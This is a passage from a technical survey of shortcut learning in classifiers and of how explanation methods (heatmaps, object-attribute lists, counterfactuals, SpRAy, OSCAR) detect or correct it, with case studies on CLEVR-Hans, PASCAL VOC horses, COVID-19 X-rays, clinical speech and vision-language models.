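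The other four methods had their own advantage, correct labels for the confounder in every picture. (Delzer and Bender often failed to get these labels by clustering heatmaps.) But with two validation pictures per rare group, choosing good settings depended partly on luck, especially for RR-ClArC, where small changes in settings could make a large difference.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The results of Dembinsky and colleagues and of Delzer and Bender are compatible because the two groups use "explanation-based" for different interventions. None of the five methods in the comparison constrains a saliency map. Counterfactual distillation changes the training pictures, and so does sufficiency, the most effective objective for the clothing pictures. The network then trains on examples in which the shortcut no longer helps, so relying on it raises the task loss directly.

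RR-ClArC is the closest to a constraint on an explanation, and it improved eight of the nine networks. It penalises the use of a property inside the network rather than a region of the picture, so it can in principle target a colour. It did best on the first version of the tumour task, where the confounder is a colour cast. But someone first has to know the confounder and label enough pictures that have it.

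Counterfactuals are also more closely tied to a network's behaviour than heatmaps are. An edited picture counts as an explanation only if it changes the network's answer, so it shows something the answer depends on. A heatmap, however, can improve while the network still uses the same shortcut.

Neither study used CLEVR-Hans, but counterfactual distillation could in principle add new combinations of objects to the training data, which a mask can't. Starting from a class 1 scene, the program might repaint the large grey cube red, which would change the network's prediction. A teacher who knows the rule would still label the scene class 1, so the training data would gain a large red cube next to a large cylinder. The generative model would have to produce that combination without having seen it, although large red cubes appear among the filler objects of the other classes. According to Delzer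 and Bender, the method has worked on simpler data in which the rare groups had no examples. With seven classes it would also take a lot of computation, because the program usually edits a picture towards one other class at a time.

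## Explanations that name objects and attributes

Because a mask can't separate a cube's colour from its shape, Stammer and colleagues built a second classifier, which works from a list of objects and their attributes. "Grey" is a separate entry in that list, so an explanation can mark it and a person can tell the classifier not to use it.

### From a picture to a list

The model begins with Slot Attention, a method that divides a scene into objects. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of cells, and ten "slots" compete for these cells. If cell $p$ has the vector $u_p$ and slot $k$ has the vector $s_k$, both of length $D$, then the slot receives this share of the cell:

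$$B_{pk} = \frac{\exp(u_p \cdot s_k / \sqrt{D})}{\sum_m \exp(u_p \cdot s_m / \sqrt{D})}$$

The shares of each cell add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. For example, if two slots have scaled products of 2 and 0 for a cell, the first gets 88% of it. Each slot then updates its vector using the cells, weighted by its shares, and the shares are recalculated. After three rounds, each slot should represent a single object or none.

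A small network then reads the attributes from each slot. It gives each object 15 entries, one for each possible shape, size, colour and material. A large grey metal cube has a 1 for "large", "grey", "metal" and "cube", and a 0 for the other eleven. Further numbers give each object's position. Finally, a Set Transformer, a network for inputs whose order has no meaning, assigns the class. It can relate objects to one another, which a rule like "a large cube and a large cylinder" requires.

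Stammer and colleagues first trained Slot Attention on original CLEVR scenes, with labels for the attributes of every object. Colour and shape are independent in those scenes, so this training did not encourage the model to confuse "cube" with "grey". The Set Transformer then learned the classes from the confounded images.

To explain a decision, they applied Integrated Gradients to the list, with a baseline of all zeros, and kept only the positive scores. (This follows the paper's text. The printed formula takes the minimum of each score and zero, which would keep the negative scores instead.) The result might be "large, grey, cube" for one object and "large, cylinder" for another. Displaying the cells assigned to each object's slot also shows where the object is.

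### What a list can reveal and what it can miss

A small calculation shows what such a list adds to a heatmap. Let $l$, $g$ and $c$ be the entries for "large", "grey" and "cube", and let $o$ be the sum of the entries for the other seven colours. Here are the Integrated Gradients scores of three possible models for a large grey cube:

| Model | Large | Grey | Cube | Total for the object | Output if the cube is red |
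|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $lc$ (any large cube) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| $lgc$ (a large grey cube) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | 0 |
| $lc(1-o)$ (a large cube of no other colour) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |

A heatmap with one number per object would show only the total, which is the same for all three. The list separates $lc$ from $lgc$ because "grey" gets a score only when the model uses that entry. To this extent, Stammer and colleagues are right that object-level explanations can identify confounders that heatmaps can't.

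But the list for $lc(1-o)$ is identical to the one for $lc$, although this model also accepts only grey cubes, which it distinguishes by the absence of every other colour. The entries for those colours are 0 in both the scene and the baseline, so Integrated Gradients can't give them a score. With a red cube, "red" would score −⅓, but keeping only positive scores would remove it. Both shortcut models fit the confounded training scenes as well as $lc$ does, so training on those scenes gives no reason to expect one shortcut rather than the other.

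Editing the list avoids the problem. Changing "grey" to "red" and running the classifier again lowers the output of both shortcut models from 1 to 0. This is equivalent to the recolouring test but needs no rendering, and it takes little enough compute to run for every attribute. An object allows eleven single changes (seven colours, two shapes, one size and one material), so a scene of ten objects needs 110 runs. Testing every change also removes the main drawback of querying a model directly, which was that someone had to suspect colour beforehand. The search is limited to attributes on the list, however, and it doesn't check whether Slot Attention read the picture correctly.

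### Feedback in words

The object-based model also learned the shortcut. Its average accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 was 98.55% on the validation images and 81.71% on the test images, where the plain network scored 70.34%. On class 1, it got 52.98% of the test images right, compared with 12% for the plain network. If one in eight of the test cubes is grey and the model got all of those right, it also got about 46% of the others right, so it relied only partly on grey.

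Stammer and colleagues then gave the model the true class rules as feedback and penalised the squared difference between the rules and its explanations. Test accuracy rose to 91.31% on CLEVR-Hans3, and from 90.97% to 94.96% on CLEVR-Hans7. Masks marking the right objects had improved the plain network's accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by less than half a percentage point. The corrected model's test accuracy was nearly perfect when it received the correct attributes instead of Slot Attention's output, so some of its remaining errors occurred because Slot Attention misread objects.

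The sum of absolute differences between the explanations and the true rules also fell, by 73% on CLEVR-Hans3 and by 54% on CLEVR-Hans7, but only by 29% for two of the CLEVR-Hans7 classes that require counting. Stammer and colleagues suspect that the Set Transformer counts poorly. These reductions measure plausibility, because the true rules are the ones people wanted the model to use. Training had also penalised nearly the same quantity, so a reduction was expected. The rise in test accuracy is better evidence that the model's behaviour changed.

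Feedback on individual images takes a lot of work, but when an explanation lists objects and attributes, one rule can cover many images. In a separate experiment, Stammer and colleagues applied the rule "never grey" to every image of every class. The rule penalised the gradient of the output with respect to the "grey" entries, as Ross and colleagues had done with pixels. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98% to 83.50%.

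Accuracy over all three classes, however, rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall gain as minor but don't discuss this loss. Its size is uncertain because overall accuracy varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The model, trained to ignore grey, may have relied more on other features that distinguish the classes in training, such as the metal sphere in class 2. Measuring accuracy by class after the correction, or changing the sphere's material, would help settle whether this happened.

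### Too many differences at once

The experiment can't show how much of the apparent advantage came from the form of the explanation. The plain network learned from class labels alone, while the object-based model also had attribute labels for CLEVR scenes. The explanation methods differed too, with Grad-CAM used for the plain network and Integrated Gradients for the object-based model. Either difference could have helped make the object-based model's list clearer than the plain network's map.

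The attribute labels may matter most. The model had learned to recognise grey objects before it saw any confounded images, and "grey" was one of only 15 entries that an explanation could mark. A fairer test would use the object-based model for both conditions. One group would see only the highlighted objects, another would also see the attributes, and both would say what they thought the model relied on. The corrected model could serve as a control, to measure how often people suspect grey when the model no longer depends on it. Stammer and colleagues instead presented examples whose confounder they already knew.

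Even if such a test succeeded, it would not help an engineer who has received a finished plain network, because the list explains only the object-based model that would replace the network.

### Systems that reason with rules

Later systems replace the Set Transformer with explicit logic, so the rule can serve as the explanation. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (Shindo, Dhami and Kersting, 2021) keeps Slot Attention but turns its output into facts with probabilities. If an object is large with probability 0.9 and a cube with probability 0.9, the condition "large cube" gets 0.81. For each way of matching objects to the conditions in a rule, the program multiplies the probabilities of those conditions. It then combines the results with a smooth version of "or".

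This system scored 98.18% on the validation images of CLEVR-Hans3 and 98.40% on the test images. But people had written the correct class rules into it, so it had no opportunity to learn the confounder. The result instead measures perception. With the right rule, misread objects lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, whereas the corrected Set Transformer fell nearly nine points short of perfect accuracy. One difference is that Shindo and colleagues kept the probabilities, while Stammer and colleagues rounded shape, size and colour to the most likely value, which discards any uncertainty about a misread object.

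Learning the rules from pictures is harder. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines Qwen-7B, a language model that accepts images, with a program that searches for logical rules. The language model describes the pictures as facts and proposes some rules. A converter then keeps only the structure of each proposed rule. For example, it reduces "dogs are blue" to "? are ?", which the search program might fill in as "cats are yellow" if the facts support it.

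Qwen-7B combined with the search program reached 88.37% on validation images and 81.85% on test images. On the test images, Qwen-7B scored 51.60% when it predicted the classes directly and 35.85% when it worked through similar steps without the search program. The drop from 88.37% to 81.85% could mean that some rules included the confounder. But Qwen-7B also made mistakes when it applied the finished rules to new images, so the accuracies alone can't show whether they did. Checking the rules for the word "grey" would be more direct. Qwen-7B dates from 2023, so its misreadings are weak evidence about current models.

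Peng and colleagues also report results for NEUMANN, an earlier logical reasoner. With Slot Attention pre-trained on CLEVR and background knowledge designed by people, it scored 96.67% on validation images and 97.43% on test images. Without the pre-training, it scored 67.41% and 68.15%. Neither version lost accuracy on the test images, although one was far better at the task. (The paper gives "a grey sphere and a red cube" as an example of a class rule, which isn't among the rules of CLEVR-Hans3, so its images may come from a different version.)

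*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* uses stored examples as arguments. Suppose a scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and class 1 is the default. A stored case that contains a large cylinder but belongs to another class attacks the default. A stored class 1 case with a large cube and a large cylinder then defeats the attacker because it is more specific, so the default stands. A person can follow this exchange step by step, at least if there are few cases, but the largest model used more than 900.

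The system scored 75.59% on validation images and 75.13% on test images. The paper attributes the small gap to more general rules, but the choice of features may also have contributed. The system combines attributes into units such as "large cube" and selects which units to use. If it has the unit "large cube" but not "large grey cube", it can't rely on grey, whatever the cases contain.

Its comparison with ordinary networks is also doubtful. A ResNet-18 reached only 59.02% on the confounded validation images, where Stammer and colleagues' plain network had scored 99.55%. The confounder was present in those images, so it can hardly explain the low score. The paper's conclusion that purely neural approaches can't do well on this task probably reflects how the ResNet-18 was trained. By contrast, a repeat of the original object-based model scored 98.86% and 82.43%, which confirms the gap that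 Stammer and colleagues found.

### Concepts without labels

Most of these systems need labels for object attributes, at least during pre-training. *Neural Concept Binder* learns its concepts from unlabelled CLEVR scenes by compressing and reconstructing them. It divides each slot into 16 blocks, each meant to represent one property. A clustering program then groups similar values within each block, and every group becomes a concept with an arbitrary name such as K5. A person can find out what K5 means by looking at objects that have it, or by swapping it for another concept and having the model redraw the picture.

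The concepts contain most of the information in the attributes. A decision tree that had learned from 2,000 labelled examples could read an object's properties from them with 97% accuracy. Interpreting an explanation, however, takes some judgement. The researchers trained a classifier on a version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which one object defines each class, and interpreted its explanations as follows:

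| Class rule | Interpretation of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Large grey cube | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | "A blue sphere" |

Each interpretation lacks one attribute of the class rule. The classifier may have ignored that attribute, since the shorter descriptions are enough to tell the three defining objects apart. A large grey object, for example, can't be a small cube or a blue sphere. Or the classifier may have used the attribute, but with a score below the researchers' cutoff of 0.25. For the first class, showing the classifier a large grey sphere would help decide between these explanations. One concept in that class also covered both red and grey objects, so someone looking for a colour shortcut could easily have misread the concept.

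To remove the shortcut, the researchers set all the "grey" concepts to zero and retrained the classifier. This worked better than penalising its explanations, though they tried it on only one model. In principle, a classifier could still recognise a grey object by its lack of any colour concept, as $lc(1-o)$ does. Removing the concepts for every colour would prevent this but would also make class 3 impossible to learn, because its rule depends on blue.

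*Neural Concept Verifier* uses the same concepts in a game between three networks. "Merlin" selects 12 concepts that help "Arthur" identify the class, while "Morgana" selects 12 that mislead it. Arthur receives only the selected concepts and may abstain. Merlin's selections are guaranteed to be informative about the class if they usually lead Arthur to the right class, Morgana's rarely lead it to a wrong one, and further assumptions hold that generally cannot be checked from data. Informativeness here is measured by precision, the probability that another scene with the same selected concepts belongs to the same class.

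This guarantee can't rule out a confounder. In the training images of CLEVR-Hans3, "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" has a precision of 1, because every scene with that combination belongs to class 1. The guarantee applies to the data used in the networks' game, where the shortcut is as informative as the true rule.

Trained only on confounded images, the verifier scored 99.44% on validation images and 94.21% on test images. A non-linear classifier that used the same concepts without the game scored higher on the test images, at 95.04%. This contradicts the paper's text, which states that the verifier was best in every setting. On CLEVR-Hans7, the verifier came first, with 92.23% against 90.69%.

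The game made a clearer difference when some training and validation images lacked the confounder. When 1% did, the verifier's test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose to 97.11%, compared with 94.84% for the other classifier. At 5%, the figures were 98.88% and 96.13%. A few exceptions to the confounder therefore improve accuracy more with the game, and real data may contain such exceptions by chance.

The paper also includes a comparison missing from the original experiment. A ResNet-18 trained on non-confounded images scored 97.87% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 98.71% on CLEVR-Hans7, so an ordinary network can learn the intended rules when no shortcut is available. The confounders therefore very likely caused most of the plain network's 29-point gap, although the two networks are not identical.

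### Comparing the accuracies

The next table gives each system's accuracy on confounded validation images, followed by its accuracy on non-confounded test images.

| System | Help besides class labels | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues, no feedback | Attribute labels | 98.55 → 81.71 | 96.88 → 90.97 |
| Stammer and colleagues, with feedback | Attribute labels, true class rules | 100.00 → 91.31 | 98.76 → 94.96 |
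| Shindo and colleagues | Attribute labels, true class rules | 98.18 → 98.40 | 93.60 → 92.19 |
| Peng and colleagues, Qwen-7B with rule search | A pre-trained language model | 88.37 → 81.85 | – |
| Peng and colleagues, pre-trained NEUMANN | Pre-training on CLEVR, background knowledge | 96.67 → 97.43 | – |
| *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* | Attribute labels | 75.59 → 75.13 | 62.16 → 62.87 (one class left out) |
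| *Neural Concept Binder* | Unlabelled CLEVR scenes | 99.22 → 79.29 (one object per rule) | – |
| *Neural Concept Verifier*, without the game | Unlabelled CLEVR scenes | 98.70 → 95.04 | 98.09 → 90.69 |
| *Neural Concept Verifier*, with the game | Unlabelled CLEVR scenes | 99.44 → 94.21 | 98.38 → 92.23 |

The only systems that scored above 95.1% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images used class rules or background knowledge from people. The argumentation system has similar validation and test accuracy, but it gets a quarter of the images wrong. Every system that learned its rules from the confounded images and scored above 80% on the validation images did worse on the test images. Giving a model objects and attributes as input therefore doesn't stop it from learning a confounder. OCEAN, which also works with slots, lost even more accuracy.

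It is unclear why the classifiers on unlabelled concepts beat the original object-based model by about 13 points on the standard CLEVR-Hans3 images, even though that model had attribute labels. The method of learning concepts can't be the whole reason, because a classifier on the same kind of concepts fell to 79.29% when a single object defined each class. The accuracies don't show whether anyone could have discovered the confounder from the explanations.

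### When "cube" doesn't mean cube

A list of attributes can mislead in a way that a heatmap can't, because its words may be wrong. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) examines models that combine learned concepts with rules supplied by people. Such a model can follow the correct rule and give correct answers even though its concepts don't match their names, a failure called a reasoning shortcut.

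The main example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time, and its explanation, "red light", sounds reasonable. The confusion becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts in a vehicle that may cross red lights in an emergency.

A model can easily mislabel objects and still answer correctly. In one logic puzzle, for example, a model is given two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and must determine whether they differ. If it classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, all its answers are still correct. No amount of further training on the same task would expose the swap.

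The benchmark suite rsbench includes a task with scenes like those in CLEVR. A scene is positive if at least two objects share both colour and shape. The rule depends only on whether colours match, not on which colours they are, so a model can swap the colour names in any consistent way and still classify every scene correctly. With ten colours, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign the names, and only one is right. For tasks where the number of reasoning shortcuts is less obvious, rsbench has a program that counts them before training.

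Bortolotti and colleagues criticise CLEVR-Hans because models usually receive complete attribute labels with it, which hides whether reasoning shortcuts would arise without them. Such shortcuts could arise if someone supplied the true class rules and trained the attribute detectors only on the class labels of the confounded images. A "cube" detector could then respond to small cubes of any colour but to large cubes only if they are grey. This would cause no training errors, because every large cube that affects the class label in training is grey. The explanation for a class 1 scene would read "large cube, large cylinder", which matches the true rule, but the model would fail if the large cube were red.

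Editing the list would not reveal this shortcut. Changing the colour entry from "grey" to "red" would leave the "cube" entry at 1, so the output would stay the same. Only a new picture with a red cube would reveal it, because the detector would then run again. The recolouring test on rendered scenes is therefore still necessary for a model that works with lists.

Bortolotti and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the loss function and the network's design. Training on several tasks at once can help, because a confusion that is harmless in one task may cause errors in another. Requiring the model to reconstruct the picture, as *Neural Concept Binder* does, can also help. But according to Bortolotti and colleagues, the only general way to avoid reasoning shortcuts is to train on concept labels, which are seldom available.

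They tested neural and neuro-symbolic models and concluded that obtaining high-quality concepts is "a far-from-solved problem". The suite also covers ordinary networks, using TCAV to extract concepts after training. A network might use one internal feature for both pedestrians and red lights, in which case a concept vector for "red light" would partly measure pedestrians.

Anyone who wants to trust a named concept therefore has to test it separately, on labelled objects whose attributes vary independently. Overall accuracy could hide the problem with the faulty "cube" detector, because it answers correctly on small cubes and on other shapes. Breaking down its accuracy on large cubes by colour would show near-perfect results for grey and failures for the other seven colours.

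## Shortcuts found in models trained on real data

The reputation of saliency maps rests mostly on a few cases in which researchers inspected a classifier's maps and found a shortcut. How convincing each case is depends on what the researchers already suspected and whether they tested if changing the highlighted feature changed the output.

### The copyright tag on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on a much larger collection. The other was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edges and textures in each part of a picture as statistics. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions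 of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation maps showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while in some pictures the Fisher vector classifier relied on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures turned out to have similar tags. The benchmark had been widely used for years, apparently without anyone noticing them. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already applied the method to both kinds of classifier to look for flaws in the data. The group was therefore looking for problems in general, but it had no reason to suspect a tag.

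The researchers then tested whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the map suggested. It no longer found a horse in a horse picture after they erased the tag, and it found one in a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they added the tag. Erasing the tag hardly changed the network's output. This is about as strong as evidence from a single case can be, since the map highlighted an unsuspected feature and editing the pictures confirmed that the classifier used it.

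Retellings tend to change which model used the tag and how much the tag mattered. Delzer and Bender, for example, mention the tag in a discussion of deep neural networks, but the network in this study did not use it. The tag also can't explain most of the classifier's success, because four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. In many of the untagged pictures, the classifier relied on the hurdles at riding competitions.

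### Clustering the maps

A person who looks at a few maps may never see one with a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Make a map for every picture in the class and shrink it to a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
2. Connect each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of pictures. Record the connections in a matrix $W$, with 1 for a connected pair and 0 for any other.
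3. Compute $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of connections.
4. Find the smallest eigenvalues of $L$. The number of zeros equals the number of completely separate groups.
5. Show a person examples from each group.

Take four maps that form two connected pairs. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak connection of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero now, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. Real maps rarely separate completely, so SpRAy looks for such a jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

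SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright pictures and tags in wide ones. The tags probably formed two groups because shrinking all the maps to the same square changes a tag's shape and position. Clustering the photographs, or the network's maps, produced only one main group, so the four groups reflected how the Fisher vector classifier made its decisions and not just how the pictures looked.

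The researchers already knew about the tag by then, so their result for aeroplanes is better evidence that SpRAy can find something new. It concerns the neural network that had passed the horse test. This network needed square pictures, so a program had filled the empty strips along the edges by copying the outermost pixels. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were usually plain blue. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane maps that highlighted the strips. The researchers had overlooked this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye.

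They confirmed this by filling the strips in other ways. According to the appendix of the preprint *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score the most. Strips of a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky-blue strips lowered it the least. The strips contributed to the score, but the network did not mainly depend on them.

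Both classifiers were better at finding horses in pictures with hurdles. The network's maps marked the jumping horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle. In the appendix, the researchers concluded from these maps alone that the network didn't use the hurdle. That is plausible, but erasing the hurdles would have been a more direct test.

### Where clustering has trouble

In their 2026 comparison of correction methods, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort pictures by whether they contained the confounder. They report that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and very small groups.

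A rough calculation shows why small groups are hard to separate. With the original rule for $k$, each map in a class of 500 would have about six neighbours. The eight maps of a typical rare group could form a separate cluster only if nearly all of their nearest neighbours were among the other seven, because a few links to maps outside the group would be enough to connect them to the main group.

SpRAy can do better than ordinary heatmaps when a shortcut is non-separable. Delzer and Bender explain that it can also cluster importance scores from a network's deeper layers, where colour and shape may occupy different channels. A person couldn't read those scores as a picture, but SpRAy can still group them. In one of their examples, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the network classified by colour from those it classified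 by shape.

This worked because half of the zeros were white. The class 1 training images in CLEVR-Hans have no such second group. Adding images with cubes of other colours would create one, but anyone who had those images could find the problem by measuring accuracy on them.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and examined what the networks had learned.

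The researchers had good reason to expect a shortcut before they made any saliency maps. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection that drew on figures in scientific publications and other online sources. The more than 112,000 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original networks when only X-rays with visible signs of the disease counted as positive.

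The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs, but they also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. Since the generative networks learn how the two sources differ, their edits show which differences a classifier could use. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions on the edited images, so they did use at least some of those differences.

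Two further tests each changed one feature. Swapping the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, to imitate a different patient position, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

The researchers already knew that the sources differed before the maps helped them find out which differences mattered. The swaps prove that markers affect the output, but they don't measure how much of the lost performance is due to the markers.

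Testing on another hospital's X-rays can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays passed through the body, about as well in the other data set. If such a feature occurs with COVID-19 in both places, a network can rely on it without losing accuracy. Training on data from a single region did not prevent shortcuts either, as networks trained on the Spanish X-rays did well on new images from the same source but poorly on images from elsewhere.

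*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for shortcuts in X-ray collections without using saliency maps. Each "detective" is a network that reacts to one possible cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If it can tell positive from negative X-rays better than chance, a model trained on that collection could use the cue as a shortcut. The detectives for sharpness and contrast both did better than chance on COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not on three collections that medical professionals had put together. The method doesn't show whether a particular diagnostic model uses a cue, and it can only test cues that someone has already thought of.

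### Wolves on snow

The wolf example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They made the classifier faulty on purpose, though people often describe it as an ordinary one that learned to detect snow by accident. They trained it on 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

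The experiment tested whether people would notice the shortcut. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Two were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
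| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The improvement is large, but the same students answered the same questions about the same pictures both times. Some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations, and the two mistakes were strong hints. A control group that saw the pictures twice without explanations would have shown how much the explanations helped. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the study didn't measure how often LIME's explanations would have made them suspect a shortcut that wasn't there. Adebayo and colleagues included sound classifiers in their later blind study, and their results were much less encouraging.

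The same paper also has an example from real data, using text instead of pictures. A classifier sorted posts from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism, and got 94.0% of the test posts right. On web pages about the same subjects, it got only 57.3% right, because it had learned to use features such as message headers and authors' names. When the researchers removed many such features by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

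People recruited online then compared explanations from both classifiers, and most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. This evidence involves a real shortcut and an independent check. But participants only had to choose the better of two classifiers, and a word like a person's name is much easier to interpret than a bright spot on a heatmap.

### Models trained without labels

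Many classifiers now build on models trained on unlabelled data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), by Kauffmann and colleagues, reports that shortcuts are widespread in these models too. The researchers found them with explanation methods that extend Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

A shortcut of this kind can spread to the many classifiers that may use the same underlying model. It is also harder to test for in advance, because until someone chooses a task there are no labels, and so no confounded and non-confounded splits to compare.

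### Cues that people cannot see

Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't say which features indicate it. If sex is correlated with a diagnosis in the training data, a network can use it as a shortcut, and a person looking at the heatmap may see nothing suspicious in the highlighted area.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, which compares the maps of three models: the model under examination, one trained to make the same diagnosis from data in which the sexes were balanced, and one trained to predict sex. The method divides the pictures into regions, ranks the regions by average importance in each map, and combines the rankings over the test set. If the examined model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor.

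Two models might also rank regions similarly for a harmless reason, such as both ignoring the empty space around the head. OSCAR therefore includes a partial correlation, which removes what both rankings share with the balanced model's. With $T$ for the examined model, $S$ for the sex predictor and $B$ for the balanced model, the standard formula is

$$r_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\, r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}$$

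Suppose $r_{TB}$ is 0.6 and $r_{SB}$ is 0.5. If $r_{TS}$ is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the balanced model accounts for all the resemblance. If $r_{TS}$ is 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.58, which suggests a shortcut.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations changed with how strongly the attribute was associated with the label in training. Weakening the suspicious regions at test time also reduced differences in accuracy between groups, which is some evidence that those regions mattered. But Achara and colleagues describe the evidence from OSCAR itself as correlational, and two models can rely on the same region for different reasons.

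OSCAR has an advantage over ordinary heatmaps because nobody has to recognise the cue. However, someone has to suspect that the model is using sex, and they need sex labels for the training pictures and enough pictures to train a balanced model.

### Diagnoses from silence

Shortcuts in sound recordings can be just as hard to notice. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, examined five collections of clinical speech by training classifiers on the parts of the recordings in which nobody speaks, so that a diagnosis couldn't depend on how the patient talks. They were suspicious because an earlier study had detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of another collection.

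The table gives their F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect, using features from wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech model:

| Collection | Task | First second | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired muscle control in speech) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
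| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For TORGO, silence was at least as informative as speech, which strongly suggests a problem with the recordings. The depression result is weaker than it looks because about 76% of the people in that collection are not depressed. A classifier that always predicts "not depressed" would score roughly 0.66, and the classifier for full recordings did only a little better. A classifier using only silence could match that score without relying much on a shortcut.

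The two Parkinson's collections gave mixed results. Silence did worse than speech in the table, but for Neurovoz it did almost as well as speech with two other sets of features. The tests were also small. Jouaiti and Ma set aside a fifth of the speakers for testing, which is only three of the 15 in TORGO.

Jouaiti and Ma used an explanation method only for TORGO, where Shapley values ranked loudness highest. Loudness can depend on the microphone and its distance from the speaker, but dysarthria also affects how loudly people talk, so the explanation alone can't show whether the classifier relied on a shortcut or a symptom. After they equalised the loudness of the recordings, the classifier relied on other features and scored 0.83, compared with 0.82 before on full recordings with the same feature set. It evidently didn't need loudness, but the score doesn't show whether the features that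 replaced it were any more closely related to dysarthria.

### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models take pictures and text and answer in words, so they can learn shortcuts from the text as well as the pictures. *CHIMERA* (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models on questions about Wikipedia diagrams, after discarding questions that an AI model could answer without the diagram. When asked to identify things in the diagrams, some models still did about as well without the diagrams as with them. They were relying on the wording of the questions and answer options, which a heatmap of the picture could not show.

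The evidence for visual shortcuts was weaker. The models correctly identified 80.6% of the items in the original diagrams and 76.1% in simplified graphs with the same content. Chi and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the models had memorised some of the originals, but consider the effect slight.

Several studies of medical models do use saliency maps. *See-in-Pairs* (2025) applied occlusion to two versions of QwenVL. One version received only the patient's chest X-ray, and its maps spread to the background and the side markers, like those of the COVID-19 networks. The other also received a healthy person's X-ray for comparison, and its maps concentrated more on the lungs. The paper bases this comparison on example pictures. Swapping the markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would show how much the markers influence the diagnosis.

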